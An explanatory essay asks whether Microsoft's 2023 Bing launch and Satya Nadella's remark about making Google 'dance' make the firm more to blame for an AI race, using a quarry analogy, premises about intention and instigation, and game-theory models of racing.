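# Deliberately provoking a rival into an AI race: does it increase a firm's blame?

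## What Nadella said, and the argument for greater blame

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft launched a new version of its web search engine, Bing, which ran on a language model from the AI company OpenAI. The same day Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the technology site The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google, the dominant company in web search, "dance". Writers on AI risk soon cited the launch as an example of an AI race, a contest in which each developer's speed gives the others a reason to hurry, even if safety suffers. Nadella's remark also raises the general ethical question of whether a firm that openly tries to provoke a competitor into racing is more to blame for an AI race than a firm that merely takes part in one.

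### The launch and the remark

Microsoft was a distant second in search. Google had about 93% of the market and Bing slightly over 3%, according to figures from the analytics firm Statcounter cited in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (Bove, 2023). The startup OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and drawn millions of users. Microsoft had been OpenAI's partner since 2019 and had just made another large investment in it, reportedly as much as $10 billion, according to DW's *Microsoft hopes AI can save Bing from Google search hegemony* (2023).

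The new Bing answered questions in full sentences with links to its sources, held a conversation, and drafted emails and travel plans. In its launch announcement, Microsoft (2023) described the underlying OpenAI model as more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search. Few people could use the new Bing yet. Visitors could try sample queries and join a waiting list, and the company planned to extend the preview to millions in the coming weeks. Microsoft also described safeguards against misinformation and harmful content, and said it was releasing the product at this stage because it needed feedback from real-world use to improve its models.

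Google had been slower to release such tools. Bass (2023) reported in *Microsoft just unveiled its big play for A.I* that Google's executives had told employees in December that a startup could put out a new chatbot quickly, while Google, with billions of users, had far more reputation to lose from errors. Bass added that Google's management had since declared ChatGPT a "code red" threat and, the day before the Bing launch, had opened its own chatbot, Bard, to selected testers.

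Nadella presented the launch as a contest. He told the audience at Microsoft's headquarters that the "race starts today" in search and added, "We're going to move fast" (Goldman, 2023, *The ‘Race Starts Today’ in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing*). In a CBS interview released the next day, he called search "a new race" and Google the company to beat.

Nadella made the remarks about dancing a few hours after the event, when The Verge's editor, Nilay Patel, asked whether competing head-on with Google's most important product would change relations between the companies. Nadella first praised Google and its staff. Then, in the passage that Bove quoted, he called Google "the 800-pound gorilla" and said he hoped that Microsoft's innovation would make it "want to come out and show that they can dance". He went on to say, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

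The passage expresses a hope about what Google would do and a wish about who would get the credit, and Nadella has since moved some way from both. Later in 2023 he called his challenge to Google "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that he testified that October at Google's antitrust trial about how hard it was to escape Google's power in search. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in 2026 for slower AI development, Nadella backed deliberate pacing, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*.

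### A dare at the quarry

An everyday case helps to separate several ideas that the word "responsible" tends to run together.

Suppose some teenagers are jumping off a ledge into a flooded quarry where people are swimming. A careful jumper waits until the space below is clear, but each jump makes the next person look timid for waiting, so the waits get shorter. This is a race in the relevant sense, because one person's speed gives the others a reason to hurry and the swimmers bear part of the risk.

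To blame someone is to judge that they did wrong without an adequate excuse, so a person can help cause an injury without being to blame for it. If Ben jumps into the water at a quarry without looking and breaks a swimmer's arm, whoever drove him there helped cause the injury, because he would otherwise have been at home, but nobody would blame the driver. Someone can also do wrong without causing an injury, as when another boy jumps just as blindly and happens to miss everyone.

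Ben is the *principal*, the person who committed the wrong. If Ana had dared him to jump right then, she would be an *instigator*, because she gave him a reason to do a wrong that he then chose for himself. Dana has been jumping as carelessly as the rest all afternoon, but she never dared anybody. She is a *participant*, one of several people doing the same risky thing, none of whom brought the others into it.

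Blame also comes in degrees. An *aggravating factor* is a feature of a wrong that makes the wrongdoer more to blame than others who did the same kind of thing. If Ben had seen the swimmer and jumped anyway, his knowledge would be an aggravating factor.

Microsoft released a product as well as issuing a dare, so Ana must also jump for the analogy to match. Suppose she jumps exactly as carelessly as Dana does, and Ben follows whoever jumps before him. Dana knows that Ben will follow her but is not trying to make him, so his jump is a *foreseen side effect* of hers. Ana jumps, and taunts Ben from the water, to make him follow, so his jump is an *intended effect*. Ben follows in both cases, and the swimmers face the same danger. People who think Ana's intention counts against her will tend to think the same of Microsoft, provided that the facts about Microsoft and Google fit the story.

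### The critics, and the opposite view

The best-known moral criticism of the remark came seven weeks later from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that AI smarter than people would probably kill everyone. In a TIME essay on 29 March 2023, he argued that the six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, just proposed in an open letter, was far too modest, and he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium. He also wrote that Nadella had "publicly gloated" about making Google dance, and added, "This is not how the CEO of Microsoft talks in a sane world."

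He took the remark as evidence of an enormous gap between how seriously "we" were treating the danger and how seriously "we" should have been treating it for thirty years. That "we" includes a great many people besides Nadella. He did not argue that trying to draw Google in made Microsoft more to blame than other developers. Someone could accept all of his criticism and still think that a company that solemnly released the same chatbot would have acted just as badly.

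Other critics that spring objected to the race rather than to Nadella's remark. Fortune (2023) reported in March that the historian Yuval Noah Harari, writing with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, argued that the race to dominate the market "should not set the speed" at which companies deploy AI. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of why experts signed the open letter for a pause, quoted Nadella's "a race starts today". It presented the line and Google's "code red", with its new fast-track reviews for product releases, as two expressions of the same haste. Every signatory the researchers heard from objected to the speed of development. In October, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others wrote in another letter that "Companies are engaged in a race" to match or exceed human abilities. They singled out no company in the passage that Fortune (2023) quoted.

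These critics come close to the view that Microsoft does not deserve greater blame, because each firm is one participant in a race that nobody chose. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) explains how such a race can arise from decisions that each seem sensible to the people making them. In its military example, leaders might estimate that giving AI weapons more control carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of them, while holding back carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. They may then accept the 10 percent risk, even if it is a risk of human extinction. Their opponents face the same choice and reason the same way, so neither side gains much of an advantage and both are in more danger than before. The paper finds similar pressure among companies, which often race to release the first product rather than the safest one, and illustrates it with Nadella's words at the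 Bing launch. It presents him as responding to competitive pressure, not as the source of it.

A defender of this view can cite more evidence. Google was already on alert over ChatGPT before Microsoft announced anything, and it was putting almost $400 million into Anthropic, which was testing a rival chatbot, according to a person familiar with the matter whom Bass cited. In a television interview that the Effective Altruism Forum carries as *Video Link*, Harris likened ChatGPT's release to "firing the starting gun", though he added that the other companies then feared losing the race to Microsoft. Even Yudkowsky's essay describes the same predicament, in which many researchers carry on because they believe that others would continue the advance if they quit. If that is how things stood in February 2023, Microsoft's boast changed the tone of the race and little else. Each developer would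 then deserve whatever blame its own haste warrants, and Microsoft's blame would be of the same kind as everyone else's.

### The five premises

None of these critics explained why a firm should be blamed more for trying to make a rival hurry than for simply hurrying. The argument for greater blame needs five premises.

1. Microsoft intended Google to hurry AI products out.
2. Google hurried because of what Microsoft did.
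3. The hurry put others at risk.
4. Whoever intentionally brings another to act dangerously answers for that conduct too, and more than someone who merely foresees it.
5. The norms of competition do not cancel this.

If all five hold, Microsoft is more to blame for the AI race than a firm that released the same product with equal care but wasn't trying to influence Google's reaction.

According to Premise 1, Microsoft aimed to make its rival hurry. A company may want its rival to respond, even impressively, without wanting it to cut its testing short. The premise does not require that Microsoft wanted anyone to come to harm, just as Ana can want Ben in the water now without wanting a swimmer hurt.

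Premise 2 connects that aim to what happened. It implies that Google would not have moved as fast if Microsoft had done nothing, but it is consistent with Google having decided freely. Google's decision was an *intervening choice*, a free decision by a second party. It came between Microsoft's launch and anything that Google released, just as Ben's decision came between the dare and the broken arm. A *provocateur* is someone who acts so that another will respond badly, without forcing the response, and the argument treats Microsoft as one.

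Premise 3 is about Google's haste. Microsoft is responsible for its own haste on any view, so the extra blame has to come from the danger in what Google did. How much blame this adds depends on how serious the danger was, and people who accept premise 3 can disagree widely about that. Bass mentioned false answers that users might take as definitive, which is a modest harm for most queries. Yudkowsky had in mind the death of everyone, caused by more powerful systems that a continuing race would produce.

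Most of the argument's moral content is in premise 4, which makes two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that a person can be answerable for somebody else's conduct as well as their own, so Ana has to answer for Ben's jump as well as hers. The second is that intending the other person's conduct makes this worse than foreseeing it. If only the first claim is true, Dana, who knew that Ben would follow her, may have as much to answer for as Ana, and a company that fully expected Google to rush may be as much to blame as one that wanted it to. Microsoft would still have something to answer for in Google's conduct, but its intention would not increase its blame.

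Premise 5 is that a firm's permission to press its rivals, whatever its usual scope, does not extend to pressing them into conduct that endangers other people. The argument needs this premise because businesses constantly try to make their rivals respond. A shop that cuts its prices to force the shop across the road to do the same has done nothing wrong by ordinary standards, and its customers are better off. Nadella described the new Bing as competition of this kind when he told CBS that Microsoft was "thrilled to be here launching Bing to compete".

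The first three premises are about particular companies in a particular year, and evidence could in principle settle them. Premises 4 and 5 are general, so anyone bringing the same charge against another developer could reuse them but would have to establish the first three again for that case. The conclusion compares Microsoft with a quieter company that launched the same Bing on the same morning but would have been content for Google to take its time. It does not rank Microsoft against Google. Ben is still fully to blame for jumping without looking, however much Ana is to blame, and Google may be as much to blame as Microsoft or more.

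## What Microsoft intended, and what a public boast adds

Premise 1 is that Microsoft intended Google to rush out AI products. Nadella's remark is the obvious evidence for this, but "dance" is vague. He could have meant that he wanted Google to panic or to build something impressive, or he could have meant very little.

### A test for intention

A plan has a *goal*, which is what the agent wants from it, and *means*, which are what must happen for the plan to reach the goal. The agent intends both. A foreseen side effect is something the agent expects but does not need. An effect is intended, rather than a side effect, if the agent would think the plan had failed if that effect never happened.

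Suppose Ana has bet a friend that Ben will jump into the quarry after her. She loses the bet if he stays on the ledge, so his jump is a means to winning it. Dana jumps in to cool off, which she does just as well if Ben stays on the ledge. The test can also show what kind of jump Ana wants. Suppose Ben waits for the swimmers to move away before he jumps. Ana still wins if she bet only that he would follow her, but she loses if she bet that he would follow within five seconds. In the second case, it is fair to say that she intended him to hurry.

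To judge what Microsoft intended, we therefore need to ask whether its plan would have failed if Google had not responded at all, and whether it would have failed if Google had responded slowly and carefully. If Microsoft would have been content with a slow and careful response, it did not intend Google to hurry, however much it wanted a response.

The test is about plans, and people often welcome things they never planned. Bove reported that in the week of the Bing launch, a factual error in a promotional video for Bard cut Google's market value by over $100 billion. Microsoft may have been delighted, but that would not show that it launched Bing to embarrass Google.

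### Four things "dance" could mean

On the simplest reading, Nadella was just boasting and had no plan for Google. His later account fits this. At Google's antitrust trial in October 2023, a Justice Department lawyer brought up the line about making Google dance, and Nadella answered, "Call it the exuberance of someone who has 3 percent share", as Pierce reported in *Satya Nadella tells a court that Bing is worse than Google* (2023). Thurrott's *Satya Nadella Testifies in U.S. v. Google* gives a longer version of the answer, in which he added that he had hoped "maybe I'll have 3.5 percent share". If he was only in high spirits, he had no plan that would have failed if Google had done nothing.

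He gave that answer under oath, which gives it some weight, but he also had a reason to play the remark down. The government was arguing that Google's deals to be the default search engine on phones and browsers shut out rivals. Talking up Bing's prospects would have helped Google, as The Decoder pointed out. According to the technology news site The Information, a ruling against Google could also have given Microsoft an opening to replace it as the default in Apple's browser. Nadella was gloomy about Bing throughout. He told the court that downloads of the new version were nothing to "write home about", according to *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella takes the stand against Google* (Naishadham, 2023).

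"Exuberance" explains why he was too optimistic about Bing's market share, but not what he wanted Google to do. He could have been overexcited and still had a plan, and in February he had described his thinking about Google to several interviewers.

Some of what he told them suggests that he wanted Google to compete. In the full interview, which Patel published as *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search*, Nadella complained that search worked only half the time. He said that if several search engines shared the market more evenly, publishers would get traffic from more places, advertisers would get better prices and users would get more innovation. "Think about what a great day it'll be," he said. A few minutes later he ended the remark about dancing in almost the same words, "I think that'll be a great day."

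His announcement of a race also sounds milder in full. He told the launch audience that the race was starting "in terms of what you can expect", according to the transcript in Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*. That sounds like a promise of better products for users. If he meant that, he would have been disappointed had Google done nothing, but he would have had little to complain about if Google had taken a year to release something excellent and well tested.

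Nadella wanted a contest, but he also wanted to do well in it. When he was asked in court why he wanted to take on Google in search at all, he talked about how much money there was in it, according to Pierce. Later in 2023, when OpenAI needed new board members, he objected to Diane Greene, a former chief executive of Google Cloud, because of her ties to a direct competitor, as GeekWire reported from his testimony in a later trial.

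There is better evidence that Nadella wanted Google to lose money. "From now on, the [gross margin] of search is going to drop forever," he told the Financial Times, in a report that The Irish Times ran as *Microsoft targets Google's search dominance with AI-powered Bing* (2023). The gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. Nadella was willing to let it shrink at Microsoft, whose search business had brought in $11 billion the year before, because he thought it would hurt Google more. He called the competition "asymmetric" and explained that any profit Microsoft made in search was extra. "For Google it's not, they have to defend it all," he said.

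Suppose an AI-written answer costs one cent more to produce than a page of links. Google handled about thirty times as many searches as Bing, so if both companies switched to AI answers, Google's added cost would be about thirty times Microsoft's.

Nadella made the same point to Patel, saying that every gain would be a bonus for Microsoft while "someone else has to play to protect it all". He told the journalist Joanna Stern that Microsoft needed only a few more users, whereas its competitor had to keep all of its users and margin. "I'm looking forward to that," he said, in the exchange that Stratechery quoted.

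These remarks describe an actual strategy, which allowed for a response from Google but did not depend on one. Microsoft stood to gain either way. If Google switched to AI answers, its costs would rise, and if it did not switch and people liked the new Bing, it would lose users. The strategy also did not require Google to be careless. A thoroughly tested AI search engine costs as much to run as a hastily tested one, and Google would have kept losing users during the testing.

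That leaves the possibility that Microsoft wanted Google to release AI in haste, as premise 1 claims. Microsoft might have hoped to lure a cautious company with a strong reputation to lose into releasing something embarrassing. A careful response from Google would have ruined that plan. But Nadella did not describe such a plan in his interviews, and Microsoft's commercial interest lay mostly in Google not responding at all, since that would have helped Bing's market share the most.

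### Microsoft's private reasons

Documents that later came out give some idea of what Microsoft's executives were telling each other, and they are mostly about Microsoft's own position.

In 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates an email with the subject line "thoughts on OpenAI". Scott had looked into how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training AI models and had become "very, very worried", according to Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*. Microsoft had needed about six months to train one model because its computing infrastructure was not good enough. Scott wrote that the company was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. He also found auto-complete in Google's Gmail "scarily good", Quartz reported. Nadella forwarded his reply to the chief financial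 officer, saying Scott's email explained "why I want us to do this". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year.

A company that is years behind a rival does not usually want that rival to speed up, so the email supports the view that Microsoft turned to OpenAI to catch up with Google rather than to provoke it. But the email was written nearly four years before the Bing launch, and a company's aims can change once it thinks it has caught up. The email still establishes that Nadella already knew how capable Google was when he dared it to dance.

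Two later documents concern survival and profit, goals Microsoft could have reached whether or not Google hurried. In April 2022 Nadella wrote in an internal email that he feared Microsoft would become "the next IBM" and OpenAI the next Microsoft (The Next Web, *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’*). Planning documents from early 2023, the time of the Bing launch, set a target return of $92 billion on Microsoft's investments in OpenAI (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment*, 2026).

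The New York Times published more damaging evidence in April 2023, in a report that also ran in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, had warned in an internal email that March that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about "things that can be fixed later". The Times also reported that Nadella decided in the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready, then pushed every product team to adopt AI. Five current and former employees said that Microsoft did not consistently enforce its guidelines on responsible AI. The company broke up one of its largest AI ethics teams in autumn 2022 and laid off the remaining members in March 2023. Natasha Crampton, who led responsible AI at Microsoft, replied that hundreds of employees were still working on ethics and that the company's years of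 preparation had allowed it to "move nimbly and thoughtfully".

All this is evidence that Microsoft was in a hurry. It is much weaker evidence that Microsoft wanted Google to hurry, and part of Schillace's email suggests the opposite. He wrote that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run "just because they got started first", sometimes by a matter of weeks. Anyone who believes that should want competitors to be late. The report does make it hard to believe that Microsoft wanted Google to take its time for safety's sake. A company that puts off worrying about its own product is unlikely to worry much about a rival's, but that doesn't mean it wants the rival to be careless.

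Outside observers have tended not to distinguish Microsoft's aim from the result. Meyer, for example, writes in *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race* (2023) that Nadella's "pedal-to-the-metal strategy" had "forced Google to scramble". Even if that is right, Microsoft could have had that effect without intending it.

A chief executive's wishes are not automatically the company's. Nadella's words count as evidence of Microsoft's intention when he is speaking as its chief executive about a decision he has the authority to make, and when the company acts accordingly. His interviews in February 2023 meet that standard. He gave them on Microsoft's campus, hours after the launch, and explained the strategy behind a product he had championed. Schillace's email carries less weight, because he was one executive among many and the Times did not report that Nadella had endorsed it. The wish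 for people to know who had made Google dance also sounds more like Nadella's own than the company's, since he told Patel he had waited twenty years to bring competition to search.

### How close a quick response is to a careless one

The evidence so far suggests that Microsoft wanted Google to respond but did not particularly need the response to be dangerous. Someone who accepts the argument for greater blame may object that if Google could realistically respond quickly only by cutting corners, then wanting a quick response amounts to wanting Google to cut corners.

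Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. In an example that Philippa Foot made famous in 1967, a large man gets stuck in the mouth of a cave while floodwater rises behind him, and the people trapped inside have a stick of dynamite. Suppose they use it and claim that they intended only to blow him to pieces, and that his death was a side effect. Their claim passes the failure test, since they would have escaped just as well if he had somehow survived. Foot thought the claim ridiculous, and nearly everyone agrees. Being blown to pieces is too close to dying for anyone to intend the first without intending the second.

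The facts about Google give the objection some force. Google already had a chatbot by February 2023. It had announced one called Meena in 2020 and kept it from the public because it judged the system too risky to release, according to the people who spoke to the Times. Caution was a large part of what was holding Google back, so an obvious way for it to go faster was to be less cautious. Newspaper readers could have known this before the Bing launch. Eleven days earlier, on 27 January, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported pressure inside Google and Meta to move faster, "potentially sweeping safety concerns aside", and mentioned that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harms.

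Still, the two things are further apart here than in the cave. Nobody survives being blown to pieces, but a company can respond quickly while keeping much of its caution. It can put more people on testing, let only a few users in at first, or begin with features in which a mistake does little damage. Microsoft itself had opened the new Bing to a limited group. The less time a company has, the fewer of these options are realistic. If Ana tells Ben to jump this second, he has no chance to look at the water, and she can hardly say that she wanted him to jump but not to jump blind. Nadella announced that the race was starting that day, but he did not say how soon he expected Google to respond.

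It seems that Microsoft intended a response and foresaw, or could easily have foreseen, that it would be hasty. This claim is weaker than premise 1. To defend the premise as it stands, one must show either that Microsoft's plan depended on Google hurrying or that Google had no careful way to respond in time. Neither Nadella's interviews nor the emails from Scott and Schillace establish the first, and the second is doubtful.

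### Whether it matters that he said it aloud

Most companies that hope to unsettle a competitor keep quiet about it. Nadella spoke openly of that hope in an interview, and many people who dislike the remark seem to object to his saying it publicly.

A boast can provide evidence of what a firm intended. Without the remark, an outsider would have had to guess from Microsoft's behaviour whether it cared what Google did. But evidence of an intention does not make the intention worse. If Nadella had written the same words in a private memo and a court had later released it, Microsoft's aim would have been the same. The memo might even have been better evidence, because people exaggerate when promoting something.

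A boast can also add pressure. When Ana taunts Ben from the water, she adds to the pressure she put on him by jumping in, and a public taunt can likewise make a company's caution look like defeat to its investors and staff. If Nadella's remark about dancing put any such pressure on Google, Microsoft is answerable for that as well as for the launch. The timing suggests that the extra pressure was small, because Google had begun to respond before he made the remark. It had announced Bard the day before and scheduled its own event for the day after, and Stratechery doubted that the dates were a coincidence.

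Some people will hear indifference in the remark, as though Nadella saw the race as a game. This is close to Yudkowsky's complaint that a chief executive in a sane world would not talk that way. Nadella did talk about safety on the same day. He said it was important for AI to have "human preferences and societal norms", according to the headline of O'Brien's *Microsoft CEO says it’s important for AI to have ‘human preferences’* (2023), and he told Patel about keeping people involved in training the models and filtering out harmful content. But these remarks were about Microsoft's own product. He praised Google's talent and called the company a gorilla, and he did not mention what might happen to the public if Google rushed. Patel did not ask him about this, and one omission in a short interview is weak evidence of what he cares about. Schillace's email, which he did not write for the public,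 is a better reason to suspect indifference at Microsoft.

Blaming a company for what it admits also teaches other companies to admit less. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued that people were criticising OpenAI too much because its products and public statements made it an easy target, and that this was pushing present and future companies "toward being less forthright". Similarly, if Nadella is blamed for his remark, the next chief executive with the same strategy may say only that the company is excited to offer users a choice. The public would then know less about a strategy that was no safer. Nadella's remark did help outsiders, because a government lawyer was able to question him about it in court eight months later.

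Critch was not defending Microsoft. In the same post he called its deployment of AI "reckless" and said that it should probably lose the right to train large models at all. It is consistent to go easy on a company for speaking openly while being hard on it for what it does. Nadella's openness also deserves only limited credit, because he was asking for applause rather than confessing. We go easier on people who confess partly because they accept that they have something to answer for.

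To see how much the publicity itself matters, suppose Nadella had wanted the same response from Google but had told Patel only that he admired the company and looked forward to competing with it. Microsoft would still have launched the same Bing on the same morning, and Google would have had the same reasons to react. Microsoft would still deserve whatever blame it deserves for its aim. It would escape blame only for the taunt, which probably made little difference to Google. But employees, journalists and regulators cannot object to a strategy they have never heard of. If Microsoft had kept quiet to avoid their objections, that would arguably have been worse than boasting.

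## Whether one firm can be responsible for a race nobody chose

A defender of Microsoft can accept that the company wanted Google to respond and still say that this made no difference. If the race came from the developers' incentives rather than anyone's decision, different executives in the same jobs would have hurried too.

If that is right, premise 2 of the argument for greater blame is doubtful, because Google would have hurried whatever Microsoft did. But incentives might lead some companies to hurry no matter what their rivals do, and others to hurry only because they expect their rivals to. A provocateur can greatly influence the second kind of company but has little influence over the first.

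### How caution can disappear without anyone deciding to drop it

The structural claim is clearest in a mathematical model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

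A team with a capability of 0.9 that takes every precaution scores −0.1. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.2 and then has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

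Suppose that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and *µ*, so a small *µ* means that the teams are close in skill and that cutting corners can easily decide the race. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than watching a rival win. But the team already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and in that case it has made its own AI slightly more dangerous without gaining anything. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

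With *µ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams settle on 0.2, which gives an 80% chance. If enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is zero with two teams and 60% with five.

Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the fully hostile race between two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if the teams learn their own capabilities, and by the same amount if they learn each other's. When all capabilities are known, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a fully hostile rival will choose a safety level of only 0.3, because if it were any more careful, the rival would benefit from taking even greater risks to overtake it.

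Armstrong and colleagues found some exceptions. For example, extra teams can make the race safer if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only weak teams take safety risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat a large field.

Nobody in this model starts the race or provokes anyone. The danger depends on the number of teams, how much skill matters, what the teams know, and their enmity, meaning how much they mind losing to each other. But real companies can change some of these factors. The paper recommends lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Companies can presumably raise enmity too, and a chief executive who wants the world to know he made his rival dance is unlikely to be lowering it.

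In the model, a third team joining the hostile race between two also raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, even if it never mentions the others. When capabilities are public, a company that closes the gap with the leader adds danger too, whatever it says about its rivals. Any danger from Microsoft's boast would have been on top of what its launch had already added.

In the model, the first AI is so powerful that coming second is worth little. That was not true of a search engine with a chatbot in it, so the percentages don't measure how dangerous the Bing launch was.

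### When a company can afford to be careful

Companies in many industries, such as drug makers, gain from reaching the market first but still test their products. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) suggests that regulators, courts and customers make companies in established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. AI companies face less of this pressure. Their customers cannot easily tell how safe a system is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

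Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, call the result a collective action problem. All the companies would be better off if they all invested enough in safety, but each believes it would do better by investing less. The social theorist Jon Elster had used a stricter definition, which requires that each party benefit from not cooperating regardless of what the others do. Askell and colleagues require only that each company benefit given what it expects the others to do. This difference matters for a charge of provocation because one company can change what another expects.

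They state the condition for cooperating as a comparison of averages. Let *p* be the probability, in a company's own estimation, that its rival will be careful. The company should be careful if

*p* × (both careful) + (1 − *p*) × (careful alone) > *p* × (careless alone) + (1 − *p*) × (both careless),

where each bracket stands for how good that outcome is for the company. Anything that raises the left side or lowers the right side makes cooperation easier. A law that fines careless companies lowers the right side, for instance, and greater trust in the rival raises *p*.

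Trust also tends to reinforce itself, because a company that sees another trust it less has reason to trust that company less in return. Openness about intentions can therefore help companies cooperate, even though openness about capabilities adds to the danger in most versions of the Armstrong model. But being open about intentions helps only if they are reassuring, and Nadella was open about wanting a contest.

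### Two games that look alike

Two invented examples show how much depends on the payoffs. In both, a firm chooses whether to go slow, which means taking proper care, or to go fast. The numbers show how good each outcome is for that firm, and its rival faces the same choice with the same payoffs. Here is a *prisoner's dilemma*:

| | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm goes slow** | 3 | 0 |
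| **Firm goes fast** | 4 | 1 |

A firm gets one point more by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore go fast and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had gone slow.

The firm here was going to race anyway, so a boast can change only when it moves and how hard it pushes. If Ben was always going to jump blind at some point in the afternoon, Ana's dare may still make him jump now, with a swimmer below him, instead of ten minutes later when the water is empty. Similarly, a boast may lead a company that was bound to release a chatbot to release it before the testers have finished. The provocateur would then be answerable for the extra haste, but not for the existence of the race.

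Now change the payoffs so that each firm likes shared caution best. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, or a stag hunt:

| | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm goes slow** | 4 | 0 |
| **Firm goes fast** | 3 | 2 |

The firm now wants to do whatever its rival does. If *p* is the probability that the rival goes slow, the firm expects 4*p* from going slow and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from going fast. Going slow is better only if *p* is above 2/3. A firm that gives its rival an 80% chance of staying slow expects 3.2 from going slow and 2.8 from going fast, so it goes slow. If a boast lowers that estimate to 50%, the firm expects 2 from going slow and 2.5 from going fast, so it goes fast.

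Once the firm races, its rival does better by racing too, since it gets 2 instead of 0. This holds even if the rival was only boasting and had meant to go slow. Each firm can then truthfully say that it raced because the other did, but the race would not have happened without the boast.

A taunt can have the same effect without changing what anyone believes. Suppose the taunted firm thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival will go slow, which is just enough for it to go slow too. If public mockery makes being left behind feel worse, so that going slow against a fast rival is worth −1 instead of 0, the expected value of going slow drops from 2.8 to 2.5. Going fast is still worth 2.7, so the firm now races.

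This supports premise 2, but it doesn't by itself distinguish Microsoft from a quieter company that launched the same product. A launch is itself evidence that a company is going fast. If the new Bing alone lowered Google's belief from 80% to 50%, the quieter company's launch would also have pushed Google below the threshold, and the boast would have changed nothing. The boast makes a difference only if the launch left Google above the threshold and the boast pushed it below.

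### Which game fits frontier AI

Whether developers face a dilemma depends partly on how dangerous it is to hurry. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated developers who could follow safety procedures or skip them to work faster, at the risk of a setback that wiped out their gains. Suppose the race is short, the prize is huge, and skipping the procedures makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of a setback is above about 78%, developers learn to be careful without outside pressure. If it is below about 33%, they do better as a group by all cutting corners. They face a dilemma only between those figures, where they would all be better off careful but drift into carelessness. These results count only the developers' own gains and losses, so a rush that suits every developer could still be bad for the public.

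In a long race, where each stage brings worthwhile rewards of its own, caution does better. One successful strategy is to start carefully and then copy the rival's last move. A company that follows it will stay careful until its rival doesn't, so the first careless move does more damage than it would against a company that was always going to rush.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, show how one game can turn into the other. They discuss countries rather than firms, racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, which they think is how supporters of racing see the situation. They then lower the payoff when both sides race, because of dangers such as losing control of AI or starting a nuclear war, which gives exactly the numbers in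 the prisoner's dilemma above.

Next they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not let the winner dominate. The loser could steal the winner's models or sabotage its data centres. Even then, racing is never worse than restraint, and it is better if the other side races. The game becomes an assurance game only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation would bring its own benefits.

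So their case depends heavily on how much cooperation is worth, and they do not estimate how likely countries are to achieve it. They also warn that the order of the payoffs is meaningful but the exact values mostly are not. In their final version, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the other side also shows restraint is above one in three, so a boast that cut this chance from 80% to 50% would still leave restraint the better choice. Neither this threshold nor the two-thirds threshold in the invented example is a measurement.

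Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument about provocation depends less on the numbers. They say that a country that races may convince its opponent that mutual restraint is hopeless, and so bring about the race it feared. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply this to the United States and China. They find little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could "goad Beijing into a contest". They also say that much of the lobbying behind this talk comes from the technology industry. If they are right, people can help to create a race by insisting that one is already under way.

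Firms differ from countries, though, because a government can impose the same safety rules on all the firms under its authority, while no one can impose them on both the United States and China. Regulation could therefore free rival firms in one country from a race, although American firms also worry about Chinese competitors that American rules would not bind.

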